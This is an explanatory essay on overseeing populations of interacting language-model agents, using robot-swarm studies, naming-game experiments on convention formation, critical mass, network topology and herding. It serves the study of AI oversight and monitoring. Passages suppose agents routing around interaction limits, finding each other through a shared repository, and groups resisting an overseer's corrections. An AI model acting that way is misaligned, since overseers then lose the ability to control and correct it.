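# Overseeing populations of interacting AI agents: what robot swarms teach

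## Robot swarms and populations of language-model agents

A robot swarm is a group of many fairly simple robots that act on local information, without a central controller, and together produce a group behaviour. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text, chooses actions, uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and may exchange messages with other agents. A population is a set of agents that can affect one another, directly or through shared files and tools, so a robot swarm is also a population. Both robot swarms and populations of language-model agents can show emergent behaviour, a group-level pattern that arises from interactions and that nobody programmed into any individual member.

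Swarm engineers have more experience overseeing groups of interacting agents than people who work with language-model agents, which are much newer. Sabine Hauert, a professor of swarm engineering at the University of Bristol, speaks of two decades of progress (Hauert (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications*). People who oversee groups of language-model agents might hope to borrow what swarm engineers have learned, but whether they can depends on the details of how a swarm works.

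### A swarm held together by radio

In *Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile Robots*, Nembrini and Winfield wanted wheeled robots to stay together in open space, with no walls, no map and no way to sense where the others were heading. Each robot had a short-range radio and a collision sensor with an even shorter range.

Two robots drive forward, and at regular intervals each one broadcasts a message and listens for the other's. A robot that hears nothing turns through 180 degrees, and when contact returns it picks a new heading at random. The pair then wanders as if joined by an elastic band. Both robots have to turn. They drive at the same speed, so if only one turned, it could chase the other forever.

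In a larger group the same rule works badly, because robots that turn back at every lost contact contract into a clump. The fix is for each robot to turn back only when the number of neighbours it can hear falls below a threshold, α. According to Winfield, Liu and colleagues, in *Modelling a Wireless Connected Swarm of Mobile Robots*, a high α gives a small, dense swarm and a low α a large, loose one. They call the swarm coherent if any break in its radio network lasts less than a set time. No robot's program refers to coherence or the size of the group, and the swarm stays together through the robots' interactions.

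The group can also fail while every robot follows the rule exactly. In Nembrini and Winfield's simulations of the α rule, the swarm was still whole at the end of 85% of runs with 20 robots, but only 66% of runs with 60. The swarm can split where a single radio link joins two clusters. The robot at one end of the link has plenty of neighbours on its own side, so when the link breaks, its neighbour count stays above α and it drives on, leaving two separate swarms.

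They addressed this by having each robot also broadcast its list of neighbours. When robot A loses contact with robot B, A checks how many of its remaining neighbours are still in contact with B, and turns back if that number is at most a second threshold, β. In simulation, β = 2 was enough, and larger swarms no longer had weaker networks.

Once the robots had a light sensor, the same rule also moved the swarm towards a lamp, although no robot could tell where the lamp was. The sensor registers only whether a robot is lit, and a robot in the way shades the one behind it. Lit robots turn back every time they lose a contact, while shaded robots keep the ordinary β. The lit side therefore bunches together, and the other robots drift in around it and become lit in turn, so the whole swarm slowly advances.

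In their modelling paper, Winfield and colleagues state that the shared-neighbour rule completely overcomes the splitting problem. The evidence from real robots is much weaker. Nembrini and Winfield's group of seven robots typically split up after about two minutes, enough time for about 35 rounds of messages, compared with 1,000 in a successful simulated run. They mainly blamed the infrared collision sensors, which all used the same frequency and triggered each other, making robots swerve to avoid obstacles that were not there. They acknowledged that they had not definitively proven the rule on that hardware.

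### Emergence as a goal and as a fault

Most engineers would regard a machine as defective if it crept towards a lamp without anyone having programmed it to. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* that existing rules for responsible robotics do not suffice for swarms, mainly because swarm designers want emergent properties like this one. In a conventional system, including a team of robots under central control, an emergent property is a bug that somebody must fix.

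Both attitudes are reasonable. The builder of a lift wants the behaviour of the whole to follow from the specifications of the parts, because any other behaviour is untested. The swarm engineer can't work this way. No robot can see the whole group, so none could carry out the instruction "stay together", and the engineer has to choose local rules that produce that result when the robots interact. According to the governance paper, the swarm also gains robustness with almost no extra effort, because no robot has a fixed role, which lets the others reorganise when one drops out, and because there is no central controller to lose.

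The drawback is that swarms are less predictable. Chance affects every run of a typical swarm. The modelling paper notes that many swarm algorithms are supported only by simulation, which explores a small part of the possible settings and so gives weak evidence that an algorithm is correct in general. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) adds that the field still lacks general design principles, and that behaviours discovered in simulation are extremely difficult to move onto physical robots.

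Emergence is welcome only when someone intended it. The governance paper's imagined deployments include courier robots that gather on a road or in front of a hospital entrance, and floating pollution sensors that drift into clumps, which the paper calls "robot-bergs". Each courier might be small, light and harmless, but a group of them could block the road or the entrance. For this reason, Winfield and colleagues insist on human monitoring and, if necessary, intervention, and the ten safety questions they adopt from earlier work treat the swarm separately from the single robot.

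### How far swarms have left the laboratory

In the same paper, accepted in November 2024, they wrote that to the best of their knowledge no commercial swarm was operating in the real world. There had been demonstrations, mostly within research projects. They cited a forecast that swarms would be working in agriculture and inspection by 2030, and in cities within ten years.

Civilian work since then seems to have moved towards that point without reaching it. *SwarmNxt* (2026), which presents an open-source drone swarm platform, still describes fully autonomous search and rescue as an active area of research. Small research drones are easy to fly in groups but lack the computing power to navigate complex surroundings, while more capable drones are hard to deploy. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) tested outdoors a collision-avoidance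 method whose core principles had been validated only in simulation. The experimenters tried 140 times to force a collision; the software detected every attempt, on average 3.2 seconds ahead, and the robots avoided every collision. However, the paper found that the software's effectiveness depended heavily on the electronics it ran on.

It is unclear how often drones operate as swarms in the war in Ukraine. Swarmer (2026), a drone-software company founded there, claims that its technology has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in the country since April 2024, but its announcement does not give the number in which several drones coordinated with one another. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes small operations, in which a single operator controls one scout and two bombers, and company tests of up to 25 drones. blue News' *Ukraine relies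 on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) quotes the director of Ukraine's defence AI centre as saying that the technology was in its test phase. Some of the confusion comes from the word itself. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes the routine use of "swarm" for any large Russian drone attack. A hundred drones that fly at once without reacting to each other are not a swarm in the sense used here.

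The statement about commercial deployment probably now needs a qualification for military use. But the evidence researchers can inspect, with known rules and repeated runs, still comes mostly from laboratories and simulation.

### How language-model agents come to interact

*Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum, 2025) compares two uses of the word "agent". In agent-based modelling, an agent is an autonomous entity that follows predefined rules in its own neighbourhood, and researchers study the global pattern that many agents produce. In recent AI work, an agent is a program that pursues a particular goal, such as managing a workflow, and developers care whether it completes the task. Language-model agents mostly belong to the second tradition. But when several of them can affect each other, researchers also have reason to ask what global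 pattern they produce, even if nobody intended a simulation.

In an assigned team, a developer deliberately sets up the interaction by giving each agent a role (one plans, one writes code, one reviews it) and fixing which agent reports to which. On an open platform, such as a forum or a marketplace, agents run by different people meet without anyone having chosen who takes part, and an operator may know nothing about the other people's agents.

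Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages, when one edits a document or leaves a note in a code repository and another reads it later. Swarm researchers call this stigmergy: one robot changes the environment, and another senses the change and acts differently. It is easy to overlook because nobody has to set up a channel. In July 2026, agents in a security evaluation at OpenAI found each other this way through a software repository. In *AI: the swarm is here*, Baronchelli (writing as baronca) argues from this incident that testing each of a system's components does not amount to testing the system. He compares this to banks that look sound individually but still bring each other down through their connections.

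### Differences that decide whether a lesson transfers

In *LLM2Swarm*, Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2024) gave each robot in a simulated swarm its own language model, which received the robot's sensor readings and its neighbours' messages and returned actions. They also used language models to write ordinary robot programs in advance. The difficulties they found reflect several of the contrasts between robots and language-model agents.

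Reach is the plainest one. A robot can hear only what is within radio range, and only so many robots fit there. Nembrini and Winfield put the maximum number of neighbours at

$$M = \left\lceil \frac{A_{comm}}{A_{body}} \right\rceil - 1$$

where $A_{comm}$ is the area its radio covers, $A_{body}$ is the area of its body, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the radio covers fifty times the area of the body, a robot has at most 49 neighbours, in a swarm of a hundred or of ten thousand. Text has no such geometry. An agent can write to any agent whose address it holds, and one shared file may reach all of them. What does limit it is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Strobel and colleagues warn that with more robots each model's input may grow too long or its answers too slow, and they propose to shrink the communication radius. Agents on a network have no radius to shrink, so somebody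 would have to impose an equivalent.

The content of the messages between members also matters. A robot under the α rule drives forward, turns back or avoids a collision, and its message is its own identity number. Nembrini and Winfield found that even under the richer β rule, a lost or garbled message only makes robots turn back more often than they need to. A message between language-model agents can contain an instruction, a false claim or part of a plan, and the receiving agent may act on any of these. Language models also follow written rules less reliably than robots follow code. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues gave simulated ants explicit rules in the model's instructions and set its randomness to zero, but still allowed for a small chance of responses outside the rules. Strobel and colleagues worry that two groups of agents that lose contact may develop such different conversations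 that they cannot understand each other when they meet again, a problem with no counterpart in a swarm of counting robots.

Robot swarms are slow because the robots have to travel. When Nembrini and Winfield raised β in a simulated swarm of 40, the group took about 100,000 time steps to shrink to its new size, and in the best of the lamp experiments a robot spent roughly one twenty-fifth of its time making headway. Language-model agents exchange text, so one agent's output can become another's input immediately. But a language model takes longer to make a single decision than a fixed rule does. Strobel and colleagues favour programs written in advance partly because the robots then need not wait for a model to answer; a small model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, produced 10 to 12 tokens (word fragments) per second. An overseer needs to know how quickly an influence spreads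 through the group, which in a robot swarm depends on how quickly the robots move.

Faults spread differently when members have a lot in common. Robots in a swarm usually share a design, but each has its own battery, motors and sensors, so one flat battery is no evidence of another. The governance paper goes further and claims that a swarm has no common-mode failure point, meaning no single fault that could take down every robot at once. That claim seems too strong for real hardware, since the Bristol robots' sensors interfered with one another. Language-model agents that run on the same model share far more than a sensor frequency, because they have the same training. A misleading passage that fools one copy may well fool the others, so ten copies that agree are not ten independent opinions. Baronchelli expects that identical agents may amplify the same error, and that a mixture of models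 may correct it or may fail to coordinate at all.

The remaining difference is planning. What a Bristol robot does next depends on its present state and perhaps on how long it has been there. Winfield and colleagues rely on this in the modelling paper. They list every state a robot can be in, estimate the probability of each move between states, and calculate the average number of robots in each state at the next step. An agent that remembers earlier exchanges and pursues a goal over many steps does not fit that model, or fits it only with an unmanageable number of states. Strobel and colleagues count planning as an advantage, since robots could divide tasks among themselves and revise the division as things change. But planning also complicates oversight, because an agent cut off from another agent it needs may look for a different way to reach it, whereas a robot that loses contact with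 its neighbours turns around whatever the cause.

These differences are matters of degree, and some may be shrinking. Hauert argues that swarms should move beyond large numbers of simple, identical robots that interact only locally, towards specialised robots that use recent AI and share information globally or almost globally. Such a swarm would lose some of the natural limits described above.

### Three means of oversight

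Population-level monitoring means measuring the state of the group as well as each member. Group measurements include who is connected to whom and how similarly the members act. An interaction rule limits whom a member may contact, how often, and what it may pass on. A group stop, often called a kill switch, halts a whole population or a chosen part of it.

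## Testing which conventions a population will settle on

A convention is a choice that members of a group keep because the others keep it. Drivers in Britain keep to the left for that reason. Agents working together on a project need dozens of small conventions, such as how to write a date or what counts as a finished task, and developers rarely fix all of them in advance. An overseer therefore wants to know which conventions the agents will reach on their own, and how many stubborn agents it would take to change one afterwards.

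### The naming game, step by step

Much of the evidence comes from the naming game, a model in which pairs repeatedly try to pick the same name and remember how it went. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) adapts the game to language-model agents. The agents all run on the same model, and a program repeatedly draws two of them at random to play. Each agent receives the list of allowed names in a random order and picks one without seeing the other's pick. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. The program then adds both picks, whether they matched, and the score to each agent's memory, which holds its last five games. Memories are empty at the start, so an agent's first pick is a guess.

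The rules do not reward agreement across the whole group. The instructions describe a game between two players and do not mention a population. If every agent ends up using the same name, that is emergent behaviour, because only the pairings and the memories can have produced it.

An older version of the game needs no language model. Each agent holds a list of words. A speaker picks a word at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty, and sends it to a hearer. If the hearer doesn't have the word, it adds it to its list. If it does, both agents delete all their other words. These deletions push the group towards agreement because a word that happens to be slightly more common succeeds more often, and each success removes the other words from two lists. All the words are equivalent, so chance determines which one the group settles on.

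### What changed when robots played it

Trianni, De Simone and colleagues (2016), in *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network*, ran the older version on Kilobots, small, cheap robots that move on a flat surface and send short infrared messages to their neighbours. A swarm has no program that picks pairs, so each robot broadcast a word at a fixed interval to every robot within 10 cm, and only the hearers updated their lists. This meant several games could run at once. The robots wandered at random between broadcasts. A robot with exactly one word in its list lit up in that word's colour.

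The team compared three versions: moving points that pass through one another, simulated Kilobots with bodies, and real Kilobots. The real ones ran in groups of 5, 20 or 35 in a square arena 45 cm wide, with 2.5, 5 or 7.5 seconds between broadcasts. Each of the nine combinations had 20 runs, 180 in all. The group sizes follow from a formula for the average number of neighbours,

$$\langle k \rangle = \frac{\pi N d^2}{L^2}$$

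where $N$ is the number of robots, $d$ the range of a message and $L$ the width of the arena. Five robots have 0.8 neighbours each on average, 20 have 3.1, and 35 have 5.4. Above about 4.5 neighbours, which takes 29 robots in this arena, the links join most of the group into one network, and a word can cross it without anyone having to carry it.

In the run that the team photographed, several patches of colour appeared and then shrank until one was left. The robots' bodies slowed agreement because they bumped into the walls and one another and got stuck in clusters. Robots within a cluster agreed quickly, but clusters rarely met. The clustering also reduced the memory each robot needed, since only the few robots on the border between two clusters heard many competing words.

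Losing some messages seems to have helped the robots agree. At the shortest broadcast interval, real robots agreed sooner than simulated ones, even though their simultaneous broadcasts interfered with each other and some messages never arrived. The simulation delivered every message. Trianni and colleagues explain that neighbours who broadcast different words at the same moment mostly add competing words to each other's lists, so losing a few broadcasts does no harm. Their simulations with 300 agents are consistent with this. The time to agreement grew roughly with the square root of the broadcast interval, so doubling the interval made agreement take only about 1.4 times as long, with about 30% fewer broadcasts. The explanation is an inference, because they did not test it directly by switching message loss on and off.

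Language-model agents don't collide, but they do act at the same time, and messages between them can arrive late or drop out of memory. An abstract model that ignores such details may get the timing wrong, as one did for the Kilobots. The robots' indifference between words does not carry over to language models. An engineer can read the Kilobot program, which is about 200 lines long, and confirm that no word has an advantage, but nobody can check a language model this way.

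### Biases that single agents do not show

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran their game with 24 agents and ten letters as names, using three generations of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each round has as many games as there are agents, so each agent plays about twice per round. With three of the models, groups agreed on one letter by about round 15; with Llama 2, the oldest, they took longer. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of up to 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds, and groups that could choose from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

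Some letters won far more often than others. Sometimes the cause was an obvious individual bias. Individual agents overwhelmingly picked A from the whole alphabet, and so did groups. But a group can also be biased when its members, asked individually, are not. When the only choices were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is not significantly different from half. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much weaker. Its groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.

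Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how the bias arose in Llama 3.1. An agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched letters 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Both habits treat Q and M almost alike, and the second pick was still balanced. The bias appeared at the third pick, among agents with mixed histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M picked M 84.8% of the time. If the letters in that history were swapped, an unbiased agent would pick Q just as often, but Llama 3.1 picked it only 45.1% of the time. Across the likely histories, M's share of third picks rose to 56.3%. Agents then met M more often, so they matched on it more often and repeated it more.

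So a single agent can show the bias, but only when it has a history. An auditor who asks a model its preference once, in a fresh conversation, will miss the bias, but could find it by presenting the model with many invented histories.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents' conventions arise spontaneously. Language models have trained on the research literature, so the agents may be reproducing what they learned about coordination games. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Another objection is that the simulation code limits an agent's options to the matched word after a success, which makes repetition trivial.

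In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked the models whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. An agent that stuck with its first successful word, as the models recommended, would obstruct agreement across the group, because different pairs start with different words. They add that the narrowing rule treats all words alike, so it can't explain why groups favour particular ones.

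The reply seems right about the bias, since no paper in the training data could have taught a model that M should beat Q. The criticism still matters to an overseer, because if recognising a game helps agents agree, they may agree more slowly, or not at all, in ordinary work that doesn't look like a game.

### Why a small test group can mislead

Calling a language model for every move is expensive. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoided this by recording the model's choice probabilities in advance. With two names and a memory of up to five games, each with four possible outcomes, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024). For each memory, they recorded the probability that the model gives to each name. A simulated agent looks up its current memory and draws a name with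 the recorded probability. The simulations agreed closely with runs that called the model directly.

They did this for four models, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, and for eleven pairs of words from a benchmark of social stereotypes, such as "her" and "his". In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a bias that single agents already had, sometimes created one, and sometimes reversed it, depending on the model. Groups of QwQ or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same biases.

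As the group grew, one word, called the strong word, won more often, until it won every time. For one pair of words on GPT-4o, the strong word won 63% of runs at the smallest of four group sizes, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the size increased. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With the pair "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

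Luck explains the small groups. A word that gets ahead in the first few games soon fills most of the memories, whichever word it is. In a large group the early accidents cancel out, and the model's slight asymmetries decide. Flint and colleagues describe this limit with an equation. If $s_m$ is the share of agents whose memory is in state $m$, it amounts to

$$\frac{ds_m}{dt} = \sum_{a,b} s_a\, s_b\, T_{ab \to m} - s_m$$

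The sum counts agents entering state $m$. An agent in state $a$ meets one in state $b$ with probability $s_a s_b$, and $T_{ab \to m}$ is the chance that the meeting moves the first agent into state $m$. The last term counts agents leaving state $m$, since every game rewrites a memory. Full agreement on either word leaves all the shares unchanged, but the outcome depends on whether the group returns to that agreement after a small disturbance. If it returns only to agreement on the strong word, that word always wins. If it returns to agreement on either word, the starting position determines which one wins. For the pair "less" and "more" on Llama, it returns to neither, and large groups never agree.

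A pilot with 20 agents can therefore give results that look random when the full deployment would reach the same result every time, perhaps one that the pilot rarely produced. A majority's influence on group members also doesn't seem to weaken in larger groups. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that it stayed stable or became slightly stronger as groups grew from 20 to 500.

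### Critical mass as a measure of firmness

Researchers separately measure how firmly a group holds the winning name by finding the critical mass, the smallest share of members who can overturn a convention by never changing their own choice. These members need not be hostile, since a batch of agents still running last month's instructions would have the same effect.

Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one convention and then added agents that always played the other. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent games succeeded again after the change.

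| Model | Agents in the group | Fixed agents needed to overturn M | Fixed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The critical mass was about 25% in experiments with people and between 10% and 40% in theoretical models. Among these agents it ranges from 2% to 67%, and even within one model it depends on which convention is in place. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q with no fixed agents. The percentages are coarse because one agent in a group of 24 is 4% of the total. The Llama 3 row is also based on only three runs per test, compared with ten for the others.

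A high critical mass is desirable only if the convention is good. A group that resists anything short of a two-thirds majority will also resist an overseer who tries to correct it with a few well-instructed agents. It makes sense to measure how hard it is to dislodge both the convention the overseer wants and the one the agents might adopt instead.

### How the contact network changes the result

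In all of these language-model experiments, any agent could meet any other, but real agents have a limited set of contacts. Theorists have long known that this affects how quickly a population agrees. *Naming Games in Spatially-Embedded Random Networks* reports that in the older naming game, the time to agreement grows with the square root of the number of agents when everyone can meet everyone, and in direct proportion to the number when agents sit on a grid and talk only to their neighbours. With a hundred times as many agents, agreement would take ten times as long in the first case and a hundred times as long in the second.

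Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulating populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents with the stored probabilities from the four models of Flint and colleagues. They used four network shapes. In the first, every agent could meet every other agent. In the second, each agent had exactly four contacts, chosen at random. In the third and fourth, each agent had at least four contacts. Nearly all agents in the third stayed close to that minimum, while the fourth had hubs, which are agents with far more contacts than most.

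With QwQ, GPT-4o and Phi, groups agreed more slowly when each agent had fewer contacts. Groups of QwQ agents with four contacts each took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as groups in which any two agents could meet, depending on the pair of words. The longest delay fell to 1.8 times with 16 contacts each and to 1.05 times with 256. Llama did not follow this pattern, and for three pairs of words its groups agreed faster with fewer contacts.

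The network seldom changed the winner. Of 42 combinations of model and word pair in which groups always agreed, 40 had the same winner on every network. The two exceptions were both on GPT-4o. When the choice was between "she" and "he" and everyone could meet, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with larger groups. When each agent had four contacts, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. The winner between "tall" and "short" reversed in the same way. The reversal strengthened as the groups grew, so chance in small samples can't explain it. A test on a network other than the one in use would have missed both reversals.

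The network can also determine whether a group agrees at all. Llama groups of 1,000 or more never settled on "young" or "old" when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had four fixed contacts, the groups always settled on one, typically in 64 to 79 rounds. They stopped agreeing when the experimenters reshuffled the contacts before every game, so agreement depended on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly. But in most of the combinations that agreed with both fixed and reshuffled contacts, reshuffling made agreement faster, probably because fixed neighbours can sustain a local choice that conflicts with the rest of the group.

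Hubs take part in far more games than other agents. A network of $N$ agents with $\langle k \rangle$ contacts each on average has $N\langle k \rangle/2$ links, and the simulation picks a link at random for every game. An agent with $k$ contacts is on the chosen link with probability $k$ divided by the number of links. Over $t$ rounds of $N$ games, it therefore plays

$$n = \frac{2kt}{\langle k \rangle}$$

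games. In the network with hubs the average was 8.64 contacts. A typical hub had 54.8 contacts and so played about 12.7 games a round, and a low-degree agent, one with few contacts, had 4.4 and played about 1.0. Yet hubs were only slightly ahead in reaching agreement. At the median, they reached a given success rate in about two-thirds of the rounds that low-degree agents needed, by which point they had played about 8.4 times as many games. How settled an agent is seems to depend mainly on how settled the whole population is, and much less on its own experience.

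The number of fixed agents needed to overturn a convention depends on their positions in the network. Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents in full agreement and looked for the smallest number of fixed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. In the network with hubs, the median was 2.6% of the population when the fixed agents occupied the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they occupied the least-connected positions.

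These numbers are closer if one counts contacts instead of agents. The 10,000 agents have 86,400 contacts. The 250 or so best-connected agents account for about 13,700, or 16%, a random 1,600 agents also account for 16%, and the 3,490 least-connected account for 16% to 18%. This is rough arithmetic on medians taken across many words and models, and it may not hold elsewhere. But it suggests that an overseer should ask what share of all interactions involves agents that won't change, rather than how many such agents there are. Some conditions were far from the median. In 27, the fixed agents had to make up at least 95% of the population, and in 15, all on Llama, the convention collapsed without any fixed agents.

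The shape of the network mattered even for fixed agents placed at random. For Phi, the median critical mass for the less favoured word was 26% when all agents could meet and 10% when each had four contacts. For GPT-4o, it fell from 10% to 5%. For Llama, the critical mass for the favoured word rose from 24% to 31%. Testing a population in which all agents can meet may therefore make a convention look about twice as firm as it would be in use, though not for every model.

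### What the simulations leave out

The stored-probability method works because agents choose between only two names. With ten names, each remembered game has 100 possible outcomes, and the number of possible memories rises from 1,365 to about ten billion. Passaro and colleagues add that a larger set of conventions lets a population move indirectly from one agreement to another, which would change the critical mass. They also fixed memory at five games, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, argue that memory and network shape jointly determine whether agents converge or split into local groups.

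The agents in these games had no tools, no task and no conversation beyond a single word. The newest of the four models in the large simulations dates from early 2025, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model. Llama did not follow most of the general patterns, which is a reason to doubt that the other three models are representative of all other models.

The length of a test can also affect its result. In most of their tests, Flint Ashery and colleagues allowed 30 rounds for a convention to be overturned. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated simpler agents that copy what most of their neighbours have been doing, along with committed agents that could swap places with a neighbour. In many settings the committed minority always won eventually, and movement reduced the number of committed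 agents needed and sped up the change. A convention that survives 30 rounds may therefore not survive 3,000, particularly if committed agents move between teams.

### What an overseer should test before deployment

The test should begin by mapping the real contact network. Message permissions show who can write to whom, and the logs of a trial run show who actually does. The map should include shared files, since an agent that writes to a file everyone reads is in effect a hub even if it never sends a message. The formula above assumes that all links are equally busy, which is unlikely in a working system, so the overseer should count interactions directly where the logs allow it.

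The overseer should test choices where any two agents would accept either answer but the organisation would not. Suppose 400 purchasing agents can list either of two equally priced suppliers first. Each pair only needs to use the same order, and nobody has told them which, but if all 400 settle on the same supplier, the other loses its orders. The overseer can ask a single agent for its choice many times, first with an empty memory and then with a range of mixed histories. The overseer should then run the whole group many times on the real network, starting each run with no history and using the model, memory and tools the group will have in use, and count how often each choice wins. Forty identical results are reassuring but not conclusive, because a choice that wins 7% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of never winning in 40 runs.

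Running the same test at several population sizes, including the planned one, shows whether the convention the group settles on depends on chance or is certain. The overseer can then start the group from each possible convention, add agents that never change theirs, and find how many are needed to switch the group when they are placed at the busiest positions, at random or at the quietest. The overseer should also record how many rounds each switch took. Reshuffling the agents' contacts shows whether the result depends on their keeping the same partners. If it does, reorganising the teams calls for a new test. A new model, a longer memory or a much larger group also calls for one.

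Few organisations can afford hundreds of full-sized trials, so most of this work will have to happen in simulation. Trianni and colleagues checked their simulation by running the abstract model, the detailed simulation and the physical robots under matching conditions and comparing how long each took to reach agreement. For language-model agents, the equivalent is to run a small live group with real tools and tasks alongside a simulation of the same group on the same network. If the two settle on different conventions, the simulation is not a reliable guide to what the full population will do.

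## Measuring how strongly agents follow one another

In the naming game no name is better than another, so an agent loses nothing by copying. Many decisions have better and worse answers, such as whether a piece of code contains a bug. Agreement on such a decision is useful if many agents examined the evidence and reached the same view. In herding, agents adopt a choice because others have, not on their own evidence, so the later choices add nothing to what the group knows.

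### When agreement stops adding evidence

Economists showed in the early 1990s that even careful reasoners can herd. *Steering the Herd* (2025) sets out a version of their model. Agents choose between A and B one after another. Each gets a private hint that is right with probability $q$, and sees every earlier choice but not the hints behind them. The choices so far give everyone the same public belief, $b_i$, which is the probability that A is right. While

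$$1-q \le b_i \le q$$

an agent follows its own hint, so its choice reveals the hint to everyone after it. Outside that range, the earlier choices outweigh any single hint. The agent makes the same choice whatever its hint, and the public belief stops changing.

Suppose hints are right 70% of the time and the first two agents both choose A. The public belief that A is correct is now 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. A third agent whose hint points to B still thinks A is 70% likely and chooses A, as does every agent after it. If 100 agents agree in this way, their agreement is only as much evidence as two hints, and it is wrong about 16% of the time. If all 100 had followed their own hints, the majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 cases.

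### How a hundred robots choose the better site

Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues (2016), in *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots*, had a swarm of 100 robots choose between two sites, one twice as good as the other. The sites were at opposite ends of an arena with a nest in the centre. Half of the robots started in favour of each site.

Each robot travels to the site it favours, measures the site's quality and returns to the nest. There it wanders while broadcasting its preference for a time proportional to the quality it measured, on average 8.4 minutes for the better site and half that for the worse one. In the last three seconds of broadcasting, it records its neighbours' preferences, adds its own and adopts the majority preference. If there is a tie, it keeps its own preference, and in either case it then sets off again to the site it favours.

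The swarm compares the two sites without any single robot doing so, because robots that favour the better site broadcast for longer. A trip to either site takes about six minutes, so when support is evenly split, about 59% of the robots broadcasting at any moment favour the better one. Suppose each robot hears two neighbours and switches if both disagree with it. A robot that favours the worse site then has about a 34% chance of switching, compared with 17% for a robot that favours the better site. With eight neighbours the figures are 56% and 19%, so robots that hear more neighbours respond more strongly to the same small lead.

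Valentini and colleagues limited each robot to at most 5 opinions in one version of their experiment and at most 25 in the other, including its own. They ran each version ten times for 90 minutes. The robots used 4.4 opinions on average under the limit of 5, and 8.6 under the limit of 25. It took 66 to 80 minutes for 90% of the swarm to agree with the limit of 5, and 55 to 69 minutes with the limit of 25. A broad majority favoured the better site at the end of every run, but the swarm was almost never unanimous, partly because some robots broke down or moved too badly to reach a site.

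The loss of accuracy appears only in the mathematical models, which matched the robots once the team slowed the models' clock by a factor of three. In the models, the better site needs more initial supporters to win when each robot hears more neighbours, because the robots respond decisively to whichever site is ahead, even if it is the worse one. A rule in which each robot copies one random neighbour is more accurate when the better site starts with minority support, but it took 1.89 times as long with the robots' settings and up to 20 times as long when the sites were nearly equal.

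Each robot visits only the site it favours. While some robots favour each site, the swarm keeps measuring both, so the robots' choices continue to add evidence. Once all the robots agree, none of them visits the other site, and in the models full agreement on the worse site is as stable as full agreement on the better one. A swarm that agrees too early therefore ends up much like the agents in the economists' model.

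An engineer can adjust how strongly these robots follow one another by limiting how many opinions each robot can use. Nobody sets this strength directly in a language model, so an overseer has to measure it.

### The pull of a majority on language models

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how strongly agents follow one another with a choice that had no right answer. They gave half the agents in a group one opinion and half the other, and named the opinions with meaningless letters. One agent at a time received a list of all the others and their opinions, then chose which opinion to support. The experimenters swapped the letters at random to cancel out any preference for one of them.

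Let $m$ be the majority margin, the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. An even split gives 0, a 60–40 split 0.2, and unanimity 1. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

$$P(m) = \frac{1 + \tanh(bm)}{2}$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and $b$ is the pull of the majority. If $b$ is 0, the agent is tossing a coin. If $b$ is very large, it always joins the majority. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, and sometimes went against small majorities.

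When the agents choose again with these probabilities, the average new margin is $2P(m) - 1$, which equals $\tanh(bm)$. A majority can therefore last only if

$$m = \tanh(bm)$$

| Pull, b | Chance of joining a 60% majority | Lasting margin, m | Lasting split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 58% | 0 | No lasting majority |
| 1.2 | 62% | 0.66 | About 83% to 17% |
| 2 | 69% | 0.96 | About 98% to 2% |

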